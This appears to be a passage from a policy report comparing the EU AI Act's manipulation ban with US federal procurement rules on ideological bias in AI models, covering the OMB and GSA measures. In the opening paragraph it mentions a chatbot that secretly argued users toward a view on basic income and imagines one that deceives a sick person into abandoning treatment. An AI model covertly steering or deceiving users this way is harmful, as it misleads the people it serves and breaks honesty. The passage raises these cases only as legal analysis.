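The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out. An unintended slant could therefore be banned, but it will rarely meet the other conditions. Even the chatbot that secretly argued about basic income would probably fall outside the ban, because a tiny shift in views on a policy is hard to call significant harm. The ban better fits a case such as a chatbot that deceives a sick person into giving up treatment.

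### The US order on "woke AI"

The American rules cover political slant more directly, but only in models that the federal government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

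The word "intentionally" excludes slant that came from training data without anyone wanting it. The order's idea of neutrality is also disputable. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of "ideological dogmas" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). DEI is contested in American politics, so a supplier that treated it as mere dogma would be taking a side.

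The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for federal agencies and dropped the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask every supplier for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- documents that describe the model, including a summary of its training and tests
- guidance for users
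- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies may also request the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired political questions. Because these requests are optional, a supplier could meet the minimum requirements without testing its model for bias. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

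Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies, and the instructions expire in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends them. In May, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) made the requirements mandatory for its own purchases. On October 20, the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract language to adapt, Harper reports.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, has moved away from the order's wording. Its new contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions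 accurately and objectively.

The GSA's clause could still apply to a slant the developer did not intend. It lets the government test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time. Suppliers also have seven days to report a significant change that makes a model's answers materially more biased. As Will describes them, neither provision depends on the developer's intent.

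The duty to report covers only changes, so a supplier would not have to report a lean the model already had when the government bought it. Government tests could find such a lean, but officials would have to decide what counts as bias. They could choose a method that measures how much a model emphasizes each side, or one that flags only views the current administration dislikes.
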